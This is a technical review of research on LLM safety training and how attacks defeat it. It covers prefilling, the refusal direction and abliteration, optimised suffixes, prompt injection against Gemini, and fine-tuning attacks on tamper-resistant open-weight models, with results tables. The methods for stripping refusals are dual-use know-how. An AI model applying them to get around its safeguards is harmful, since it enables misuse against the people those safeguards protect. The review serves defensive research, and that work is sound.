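Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of models with and without safety training at each point in a harmful answer, and found that the predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. Ordinary safety training does little to change the later tokens. People who write example answers don't start one with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once never produces harmful openings that training could penalise.

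To see why this matters, write $h$ for a harmful answer to the request $x$, $h_1$ for its first token and $h_{>1}$ for the rest. The model's probability of giving the answer is

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

In a hypothetical example, training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The model is now very unlikely to give the harmful answer, but an attacker who can get it past the first token has a 90% chance of getting the rest.

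In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the answer and the model continues it. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and some hosted services have also allowed it. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the test requests when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when it was given the first 40. Other attacks exploit the same weakness through the prompt, by making the model more likely to begin its answer agreeably.

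Qi and colleagues then trained the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows, mixed with ordinary requests. The success rate of prefilling fell to 2.8% with five tokens and 4.5% with 40. The training also helped against two kinds of attack it had not included. The success rate of optimised suffixes, which are strings that a program searches for and adds to the prompt, fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The rate for repeated sampling with unusual settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model lost little ability, with its win rate against an older model slipping from 51.8% to 49.5%. All of these were standard attacks, and none was designed to beat the new training.

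More recent methods extend refusal further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, this training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, and the model also resisted prefilling better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. This separation appears mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The information needed to stop is therefore present well into a harmful answer, but ordinary refusal training makes little use of it.

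### The refusal direction

The other finding from 2024 concerns the model's activations, which at each layer one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

$$r=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}}.$$

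The experiment covered 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Erasing the part of the activations that lies along the direction $r$ made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless requests. With $r$ added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Customers of a hosted service can't edit the model's activations, so the experiment isn't a practical attack on one. But Arditi and colleagues also found that optimised suffixes added to a prompt weaken the same signal. If refusal depends on one fairly simple signal, a prompt can overcome it by disturbing only that signal, which can leave the model's abilities intact.

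Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction in a model's activations. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbreak may suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

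The original method still works as an approximation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used it on two newer open-weight models and checked the result by adding and removing the direction. Zhao and colleagues' result may be the most useful of these for defenders, because it suggests training a model to react to the harmful content itself, which is harder to hide with a jailbreak.

### Training against attacks

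An older approach is to attack the model during training and teach it to respond properly. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, give the standard formula for adversarial training, which in this report's notation is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal T}\;\mathcal L\big(M_\theta(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the right response to it, $\mathcal T$ is the set of changes an attacker might make to the request without changing the right response, and $\mathcal L$ is the penalty for a wrong response. The inner maximization finds the change that incurs the largest penalty on the current model. The outer minimization adjusts the model's weights to reduce that penalty, and the two steps repeat.

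Training on a fixed list of attacks leaves out the inner search. The listed attacks worked against some earlier model, and they stop being the most damaging ones as the weights change. The model can then lower its penalty by learning to recognize them, without becoming much harder to attack. Searching for new attacks at every step prevents this, but only for attacks in $\mathcal T$. Zaremba and colleagues point out that nobody can list the possible jailbreaks in advance.

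R2D2, an adversarially trained version of the open-weight model Mistral 7B, shows both effects. During training, its developers repeatedly searched for optimised suffixes that worked on the current model. The table gives the share of harmful requests from HarmBench that each version fulfilled, as measured in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The last column shows the results for that paper's own method.

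| Attack on Mistral 7B | Refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimised suffixes | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Manual jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Rewriting by a language model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average over all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did best against the kind of attack it had trained on and gained little against PAIR. Its training covered a class of attack rather than a list of known examples, but the class was narrow. R2D2 also scored 6.00 on a test of conversational ability, compared with 7.60 for the refusal-trained model, although adversarial training was not the only difference between the two.

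### Circuit Breakers

Zou and colleagues tried to avoid having to list attacks by training on harmful answers instead. Attackers can phrase a request in countless ways, but an attack succeeds only if the model produces the harmful content. If the activations that accompany this content are similar whatever the prompt, disrupting them should stop even attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The method uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, many with the request removed so that the model learns to react even after an attacker gets past its refusals. The other contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, the researchers added examples of proper refusals so that training wouldn't erase the model's tendency to refuse.

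Let $a_\theta(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text $x$ and $a_{\theta'}(x)$ those of the model in training. For harmful text, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\!\big(0,\;\cos(a_\theta(x),a_{\theta'}(x))\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the new activations away from the old ones until they have nothing in common, and the maximum stops it from pushing further. For harmless text, the retain loss penalises any change:

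$$\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert a_\theta(x)-a_{\theta'}(x)\rVert_2.$$

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally, which gives the model time to recover abilities it lost along the way. If the finished model starts to write something harmful, its activations should diverge from their usual course, turning the answer into a refusal or nonsense.

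In Zou and colleagues' tests, this worked well against attacks that the training had not included. On Llama 3 8B, the attacks' average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and scores on standard tests of ability dropped by less than 1%. The increase in false refusals was a larger drawback. In a collection of real conversations, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and the Mistral model's from 2.0% to 3.4%.

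The protection also depended on the subject of the training examples. Zou and colleagues divided the harmful material into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted requests in its own category well, and the protection carried over better to closely related categories than to distant ones. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime. Developers using this method therefore still have to cover the kinds of harmful answer, though that is probably easier than listing attacks.

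The same paper compares Circuit Breakers with a defence outside the model, a probe trained on the same two sets of text that stops any answer it flags. The researchers set the probe's threshold to give about the same number of false refusals as Circuit Breakers. Over five tests on the Llama model, the average attack success rate was 32.6% with refusal training alone, 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with Circuit Breakers. On Mistral the figures were 80.6%, 14.3% and 11.2%. Circuit Breakers did better than the probe on both models, but the gap between them was much smaller than the improvement either made on refusal training alone. Since the attackers did not optimise against the probe, the probe's real disadvantage may be larger.

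The claim that circuit breakers protect against unseen attacks didn't hold up. A month after the paper appeared, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to one of the original paper's attacks. That attack requires access to the model's weights because it alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate with ordinary text.

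In *SoK*, Xu and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers against 13 less tailored jailbreak methods. On Llama 3 8B, the defence cut the success rates of ten of them by at least 76%. But it cut the success rate of a method that spreads a request over a long conversation by only 24%, and that of one that disguises the request as computer code by 29%. Zou and colleagues had concentrated on single questions and answers. The most likely explanation for the failures is that a model can produce harmful content through activations quite unlike those in the training examples, and these don't trigger the rerouting.

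### Attacking the activations during training

Latent adversarial training brings back the search for attacks but moves it inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two parts. The first, $f_\theta$, turns the prompt into activations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns the activations into an answer. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ as likely as possible:

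$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer $y$ despite the change:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big).$$

Developers who train a model to resist changes to its activations don't have to guess how an attacker will word the prompt. Role play, adversarial suffixes and foreign-language prompts can only work by changing the activations, so resistance to every change of size up to $\epsilon$ would cover a large share of these attacks. It would not cover prompts that change the activations by more than $\epsilon$.

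The search also takes much less computation than a search over text. With Llama 2, the whole method needed less than 1/700 as many passes through the model as R2D2. On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared the method with an extra round of refusal training. They attacked both the activations and, in a similar way, the model's representation of the input, so the figures are for the two attacks together.

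| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Original model | Extra refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised suffixes | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Rewriting by a language model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Many examples plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The training did not include the text of any of these attacks, so the model had learned something more general than a list of jailbreaks. The improvement over refusal training was largest, in relative terms, against attacks that search for a weakness. But the researchers still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand, although they describe this as relatively difficult.

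### The Gemini study

Google DeepMind used adversarial training on a far larger scale to protect Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes tests in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or calendar entry. The instructions are designed to make the assistant send out private details from the conversation, such as a passport number, when the user asks for a summary.

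The developers first generated varied conversations that involved many different tools. They used automated attacks to find injections that worked, then had another program turn these into thousands more. For each successful injection, they ran the model with an added warning about private information and kept the answers that did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers as examples of the right behaviour. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses instead of showing it what to write.

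The researchers first tested both models on 1,799 prompts that involved tools left out of the training and contained injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran new attacks directly against Gemini 2.5. Each figure in the table is the share of test conversations in which the attacker's best single injection extracted the passport number.

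| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Email, search over rewordings (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, proposals refined by a critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, search over rewordings (TAP) | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, proposals refined by a critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues describe the average improvement as a reduction of about 47%, but the table shows that it is 47 percentage points. Attacks that add random tokens almost stopped working, even with the calendar tool, so the training seems to have removed that class of attack. Injections in natural language became less reliable with the email tool, but the strongest of them worked almost as well as before with the calendar tool.

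Even the result for random tokens warrants some caution. Some of the team's attacks on other defences were less successful when the team optimised them against the defended model than when it reused injections found on an undefended one. As with the old image classifiers, a defence can confuse the search without removing the weakness, so a better search might raise the success rate above 0%. The comparison between the two models also reflects everything else that changed from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater capability made it easier to attack in natural language, which would hide part of the benefit of training.

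At its launch, the trained model matched other leading models in a public ranking based on users' preferences, and the researchers noticed no loss on other tasks. This matters because many people had assumed that adversarial training must make a model worse at ordinary work.

The calendar test result is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that defences belong in the weights. The search over rewordings succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained model alone, but only 10.8% of the time against the older model with a simple warning in the prompt not to reveal private information. Combining the warning with the trained model reduced this to 6.2%. Nearly all the protection came from the warning, which is outside the model, although it wouldn't suit a user who wants the assistant to share such details with someone. Nasr and colleagues also succeeded against other prompt-based defences,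 which suggests that a stronger search might overcome this one.

### Reasoning before answering

Training models to reason before they answer is another way to make refusal less shallow. A model with ordinary refusal training has to produce the right first words almost at once. In deliberative alignment, a method from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, the developer trains the model to reason about written safety rules first, so the model examines a disguised request before it begins to answer.

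Xu and colleagues tested 13 attack methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, which had this training, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 16.8%, compared with 59.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. But OpenAI had also filtered o1-mini's training data and added other guardrails, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Some attacks still often succeeded against o1-mini. The attack that spreads a request over a conversation worked 53% of the time, and one that hides it inside another task worked 68.5% of the time.

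Zaremba and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by giving o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning and changing nothing else. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and told the models nothing about the attacks. In one set of tests, the model solved arithmetic problems while an attacker, who controlled a passage the model had been told to ignore, tried to make it answer 42. In another, the model looked up facts on web pages containing injected instructions. The attackers included a language model that could revise its approach over up to 25 attempts. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero.

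More reasoning didn't reliably lower the attacker's success rate on requests for harmful information, however. The attacker often found a wording that left it unclear whether answering would break the rules. This makes sense if reasoning mainly helps a model apply a rule, since it can't supply a clear rule where the developer has written a vague one. Many of the hardest requests, such as the virologist's question, are ones the rules don't clearly cover. Zaremba and colleagues also identified an attack specific to reasoning models, which tries to make them think less.

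Unlike most defences, extra reasoning generally improves a model's ordinary work, so its drawback is the time and computing power it uses. It also seems to supplement trained resistance more than replace it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helped most when training had already made the model robust, and that model size did not explain the pattern. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed the benefit in smaller open-weight models but found that it reversed when the attacker had access to the reasoning. One plausible reason is that longer reasoning is more likely to include harmful details, even if the final answer leaves them out. A company can avoid this problem by hiding its model's reasoning, but anyone running an open-weight model can see the reasoning.

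### Teaching a model whose instructions count

OpenAI has since combined reasoning with attacks generated during training. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-5 Mini to ignore any instruction that conflicts with one of higher priority. The system's instructions rank highest, followed by the developer's, the user's, and finally any text that a tool returns. This rule covers jailbreaks when the system's instructions contain a safety policy, and it also covers prompt injections that arrive through a tool.

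The training tasks were deliberately simple. The system might tell the model to keep a PIN secret or to include a certain word in every answer, so a short program could check whether it had obeyed. A second language model, with no safety training, tried to write a message that would make the model break the rule. It tested each attempt on the current version of the model and revised it before the main model trained on the result. The attacks therefore became harder to resist as the model improved, although the attacking model was not trained. OpenAI's later GPT-Red project trained the attacker too.

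A model could do well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that an attacker had rewritten to look forbidden. The share of similar requests that the model handled correctly rose from 79% to 100%. On a comparable test from outside the project, it fell from 91% to 90%, so the training doesn't seem to have increased false refusals much. Scores in science and mathematics barely changed, but the model became slightly less pleasant to use. Its answers beat an older OpenAI model's 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

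The share of responses that followed the right instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 tests. Guo and colleagues had left jailbreaks out of the training because no simple program can decide whether an answer is harmful. Yet when they put a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became more helpful on the same tests. Training the model to keep PINs secret had also made it better at refusing harmful requests, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised attacks. The defence still depends partly on the system prompt, which supplies the policy.

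The researchers also had people attack the model, adapting their attempts to its answers. It withstood 63.8% of the attempts before the training and 88.2% afterwards. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have needed about three tries on average before the training and between eight and nine after it, which is still too few to stop a determined person.

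## Making safeguards survive changes to the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can tamper with it, which *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) defines as changing its weights or its activations. These models are the hardest test for safeguards because an attacker can run them without any external safeguards. Guard models also can't stop anyone from retraining the model they guard, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the attacker can change.

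Ordinary refusal training doesn't survive much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning updates the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples, and a few steps can be enough to remove a model's refusals. In the talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mazeika (2024) recalled that people had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 within about a week of its release, although the model resisted jailbreak prompts quite well. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own work may accidentally remove some of the model's safeguards.

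Fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists steering the activations, editing or deleting parts of the weights, compressing the model, merging it with another, and training a new model on its answers. Current safeguards typically fail against these methods.

### Training against simulated tampering

The best-known attempt to build a lasting safeguard is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR applies adversarial training to fine-tuning. It repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, rather than searching for prompts that defeat the current model, and then adjusts the original weights so that the attack achieves less.

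The developers begin with a safeguard that need not withstand tampering at all. To suppress knowledge about weapons, they train the model so that hazardous text produces more or less random activations, and it then does badly on questions about the subject. Next comes the training against tampering, which has an inner and an outer loop:

1. In the inner loop, the computer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material for 64 steps.
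2. In the outer loop, it measures how much of the safeguard has survived in the attacked copy. It also measures how well the original model still handles ordinary text.
3. It updates the original weights to improve both results, discards the copy and starts again with another simulated attack.

The main experiments repeated this 750 times. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $A$, and $\mathcal A$ for the collection of simulated attacks, the training solves

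$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb E_{A\sim\mathcal A}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy is dangerous. The retain loss rises when the original model gets worse at predicting ordinary text or when its activations on that text drift. The two constants $\lambda$ set the balance between these losses. Without the retain loss, the developers could get perfect tamper resistance by filling the model with noise.

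An exact update would have to trace how each original weight affected all 64 steps of the attack, which would take far too much computation. TAR uses a shortcut. It writes the attacked weights as $A(\theta)=\theta+\delta$ and treats $\delta$ as fixed, so that

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\;\approx\;\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}\big|_{\theta+\delta}.$$

In other words, the computer works out which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original.

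The choice of $\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. An earlier approach tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. The model learned to make the error spike in the first few steps, but the attacker quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead trains the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word. In the developers' experiments, this eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout its run.

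### What TAR achieved

The developers tested Llama 3 8B on WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Guessing gives 25%. The table shows results from the version of the paper published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The last column gives accuracy on general-knowledge questions before any tampering, without and with TAR.

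| Subject | No defence | TAR, untampered | TAR, average after attacks | TAR, strongest attack | General knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 68% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 38% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 36% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, TAR resisted the attacks better than every earlier method in the comparison, all of which averaged over 60% on the biosecurity questions afterward. But an attacker will use whichever attack works best. Of the 26 attacks on the biosecurity safeguard, 18 left accuracy at 30% or below, while four raised it to at least 60%, and one of those restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. TAR held up better in chemistry and cybersecurity, although the strongest attacks still recovered about half of what it had suppressed. It also lowered general knowledge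 by 10.6 percentage points on average, a large loss for a model meant to be useful.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the average success rate of jailbreaks was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers had resisted jailbreaks well on the untampered model, but it gave no protection against fine-tuning, after which the average success rate was 84.8%.

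In the first version of their abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Another team then tried to reproduce the results, and the published abstract changed "thousands" to "hundreds".

### Running the same attacks again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reran three attacks that TAR had reportedly withstood, at least in part. The original paper reported biosecurity accuracy of roughly 25% after two of the attacks and 45% after the third. The researchers used the original code and ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the order of the training examples. For all three attacks, the best of the five runs restored accuracy to more than 60%.

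The same thing happened with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful material towards noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the defended model sometimes became about as harmful as an undefended one after the same attack.

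Repeated attempts are a much bigger threat when the attacker has the weights than when the model is hosted, because nobody is monitoring the attempts and able to ban the account. Suppose a defence defeats four fine-tuning runs in five. The chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, and the attacker pays only for computing time.

TAR's developers traced part of the discrepancy to a software fault that made the test attacks reuse data orderings from the defence's training. After fixing it, they found that resistance was consistent for about 500 steps, then varied from run to run. Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks failed because the attacker's training became unstable in its first few steps and damaged the model. An attack with a steadier start succeeded. TAR's loss was chosen to avoid a defence that worked only early in an attack, yet much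 of its protection seems to have come from those first steps.

The retest also gives good reason to doubt that either method removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning a TAR model on the material it was meant to retain, without the hazardous text, largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. With RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour. A model can't relearn virology from text that contains none, so the information must still have been in the weights. In the first public version of TAR, the researchers could reach some of it without fine-tuning by asking the questions in the model's usual chat format, which raised accuracy from about 25% to over 45%. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

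Qi and colleagues think this work could still support limited claims, like the ratings given to safes. One grade means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similar claim about a model if its limits were clear and somebody had tested thoroughly within them. TAR's original tests weren't thorough enough, because 20 of the 28 attacks on the biosecurity safeguard used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data, with different settings.

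### Models that damage themselves

Another approach lets the attacker fine-tune the model but makes the result useless. A self-destructing model is designed to lose its general abilities when somebody trains it on harmful material. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) presents a version called SEAM.

Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the model's error on harmful text, and $g_b$ the gradient of its error on ordinary text. SEAM trains the weights to minimise

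$$\mathcal L_{\text{SD}}=\cos(g_h,\,g_b),$$

which pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful text takes a step $-\eta g_h$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, this changes the error on ordinary text by

$$-\eta\;g_b\cdot g_h=-\eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_h\rVert\cos(g_h,\,g_b).$$

If the cosine is negative, the change is positive, so each step towards harmful skill makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM also trains the model away from harmful answers and towards refusals.

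In its developers' tests, the method slightly lowered an untampered model's average accuracy on four standard benchmarks, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Harmless fine-tuning worked about as well as before, which matters for open-weight models because people download them largely to adapt them.

The threat of collapse is a limited deterrent, because the attacker ruins only a copy and can start again from the original file. The calculation above also applies only to a small step from the released weights, because the gradients change as the weights move. Most importantly, the trap works only if the attacker trains on harmful text.

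### TamperBench and TamperTest

By 2026 researchers had proposed dozens of defences against tampering, and most papers tested their defence with a method of their own. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have found resistance to several hundred at most. The benchmark runs the same attacks on every model and defence, and searches for the attack settings that work best against each one.

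Researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Another model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability. This rule excludes attacks that damage a model too much for it to be useful. Without it, the most "harmful" version of one Qwen model had dropped from 59% to 18% on the ability test.

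Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Attacks that combined harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak-style prompts were the most effective overall, producing the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. Early tests on two larger models suggest that larger models are no more resistant. Under the same type of attack, Llama 3 reached 0.83 with 8 billion weights and 0.93 with 70 billion.

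Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including Circuit Breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, more than the others. But even before any tampering, the model with TAR answered only about 18% of the ability questions correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 percentage points of that drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

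*TamperBench* then applied seven defences to three models, with similar results. An earlier version of its abstract named Triplet as a leading defence, but the published version names none and says that current defences largely fail.

Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, which allowed at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of Booster kept the score below 0.82. A defence like this might be useful when companies weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because they aren't trying to get round it.

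Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured models throughout an attack instead of only before and after. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. At each step $t$, they multiply safety, meaning the error rate on biosecurity questions, by accuracy on general tests. They then add up the products over the attack. Scaled to an attack of length $T$, the score is

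$$\text{TRI}=\frac1T\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

TAR came last of eleven models. Its score was 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in the text, and the next lowest was 0.194. An undefended Llama model of the same size scored 0.316. TAR kept answering the biosecurity questions incorrectly, with an average safety of 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144.

This score is hard to interpret as a measure of security. Multiplying by capability during the attack penalises a defence that ruins the attacker's copy, which is what a self-destructing model is meant to do. TAR's low rank still seems fair, because *TamperBench* found that the model had lost much of its ability before any attack. Each test used only 100 questions, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. Latent adversarial training's score of 0.321, for instance, is no real improvement on the undefended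 model's 0.316.

### Tampering without fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM are both designed for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) tried two older methods that need no training. One is abliteration, which permanently removes the refusal direction from the weights. The other is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer.

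The researchers applied each defence to Llama 3.1 8B and tested it with three sets of harmful requests. For abliteration, they tried up to 96 variants on each request and counted a success if any variant worked.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | Refusal training only | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
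| AdvBench | Refusal training only | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | Refusal training only | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM did little to stop abliteration, because the attack doesn't involve training on harmful text and so doesn't trigger the collapse. After a single abliteration chosen in advance, the SEAM model had lost most of its refusals but still scored 61.5% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 63.0%.

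Kuo and colleagues say in their summary that attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% figure comes from a smaller model with TAR. The starting point of below 10% isn't quite right for that model, which already complied with 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack. The paper also gives two different figures for the full abliteration attack on that model with those requests, 33% in the main results and 77% in a breakdown by number of variants.

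Counting the best of 96 variants also makes the attack look more effective. With a single variant chosen using separate requests, abliteration succeeded against SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but only 8% of HarmBench requests. With five variants chosen this way, the success rate on HarmBench was 90%, so an attacker wouldn't need to search for long.

TAR resisted better than SEAM in the main experiment, but again the model lost much of its ability. The TAR model scored 47.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the model with refusal training only.

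A related ICML 2026 study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, tested a wider range of safeguards across three models: Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary recent release; SafeLM, which had safety built into its pretraining; and a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard. One attack combined prefilling with malicious system prompts, and another removed refusals by altering the models' internal representations. Harmful responses increased substantially on safety tests. The prompting attack doesn't change the weights, so someone running one of these models at home could use it without knowing how to train one.

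Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares four recent open-weight model families, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, with their predecessors and concludes that abliteration has not become uniformly harder.

### Adding the new attack to the training

Kuo and colleagues responded to their own attack with abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It works much like TAR, except that the inner loop simulates abliteration instead of fine-tuning. At each step, ART removes the refusal direction at the layer where removing it does most to make the model produce harmful text. It then updates the original weights so that the abliterated model is worse at producing that text. ART can be used alone or on top of another defence.

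The paper reports that ART cuts success rates by "10%-20%", meaning percentage points. The table gives results from a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on BeaverTails.

| Defence | Success after fine-tuning | Success after abliteration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal training only | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
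| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

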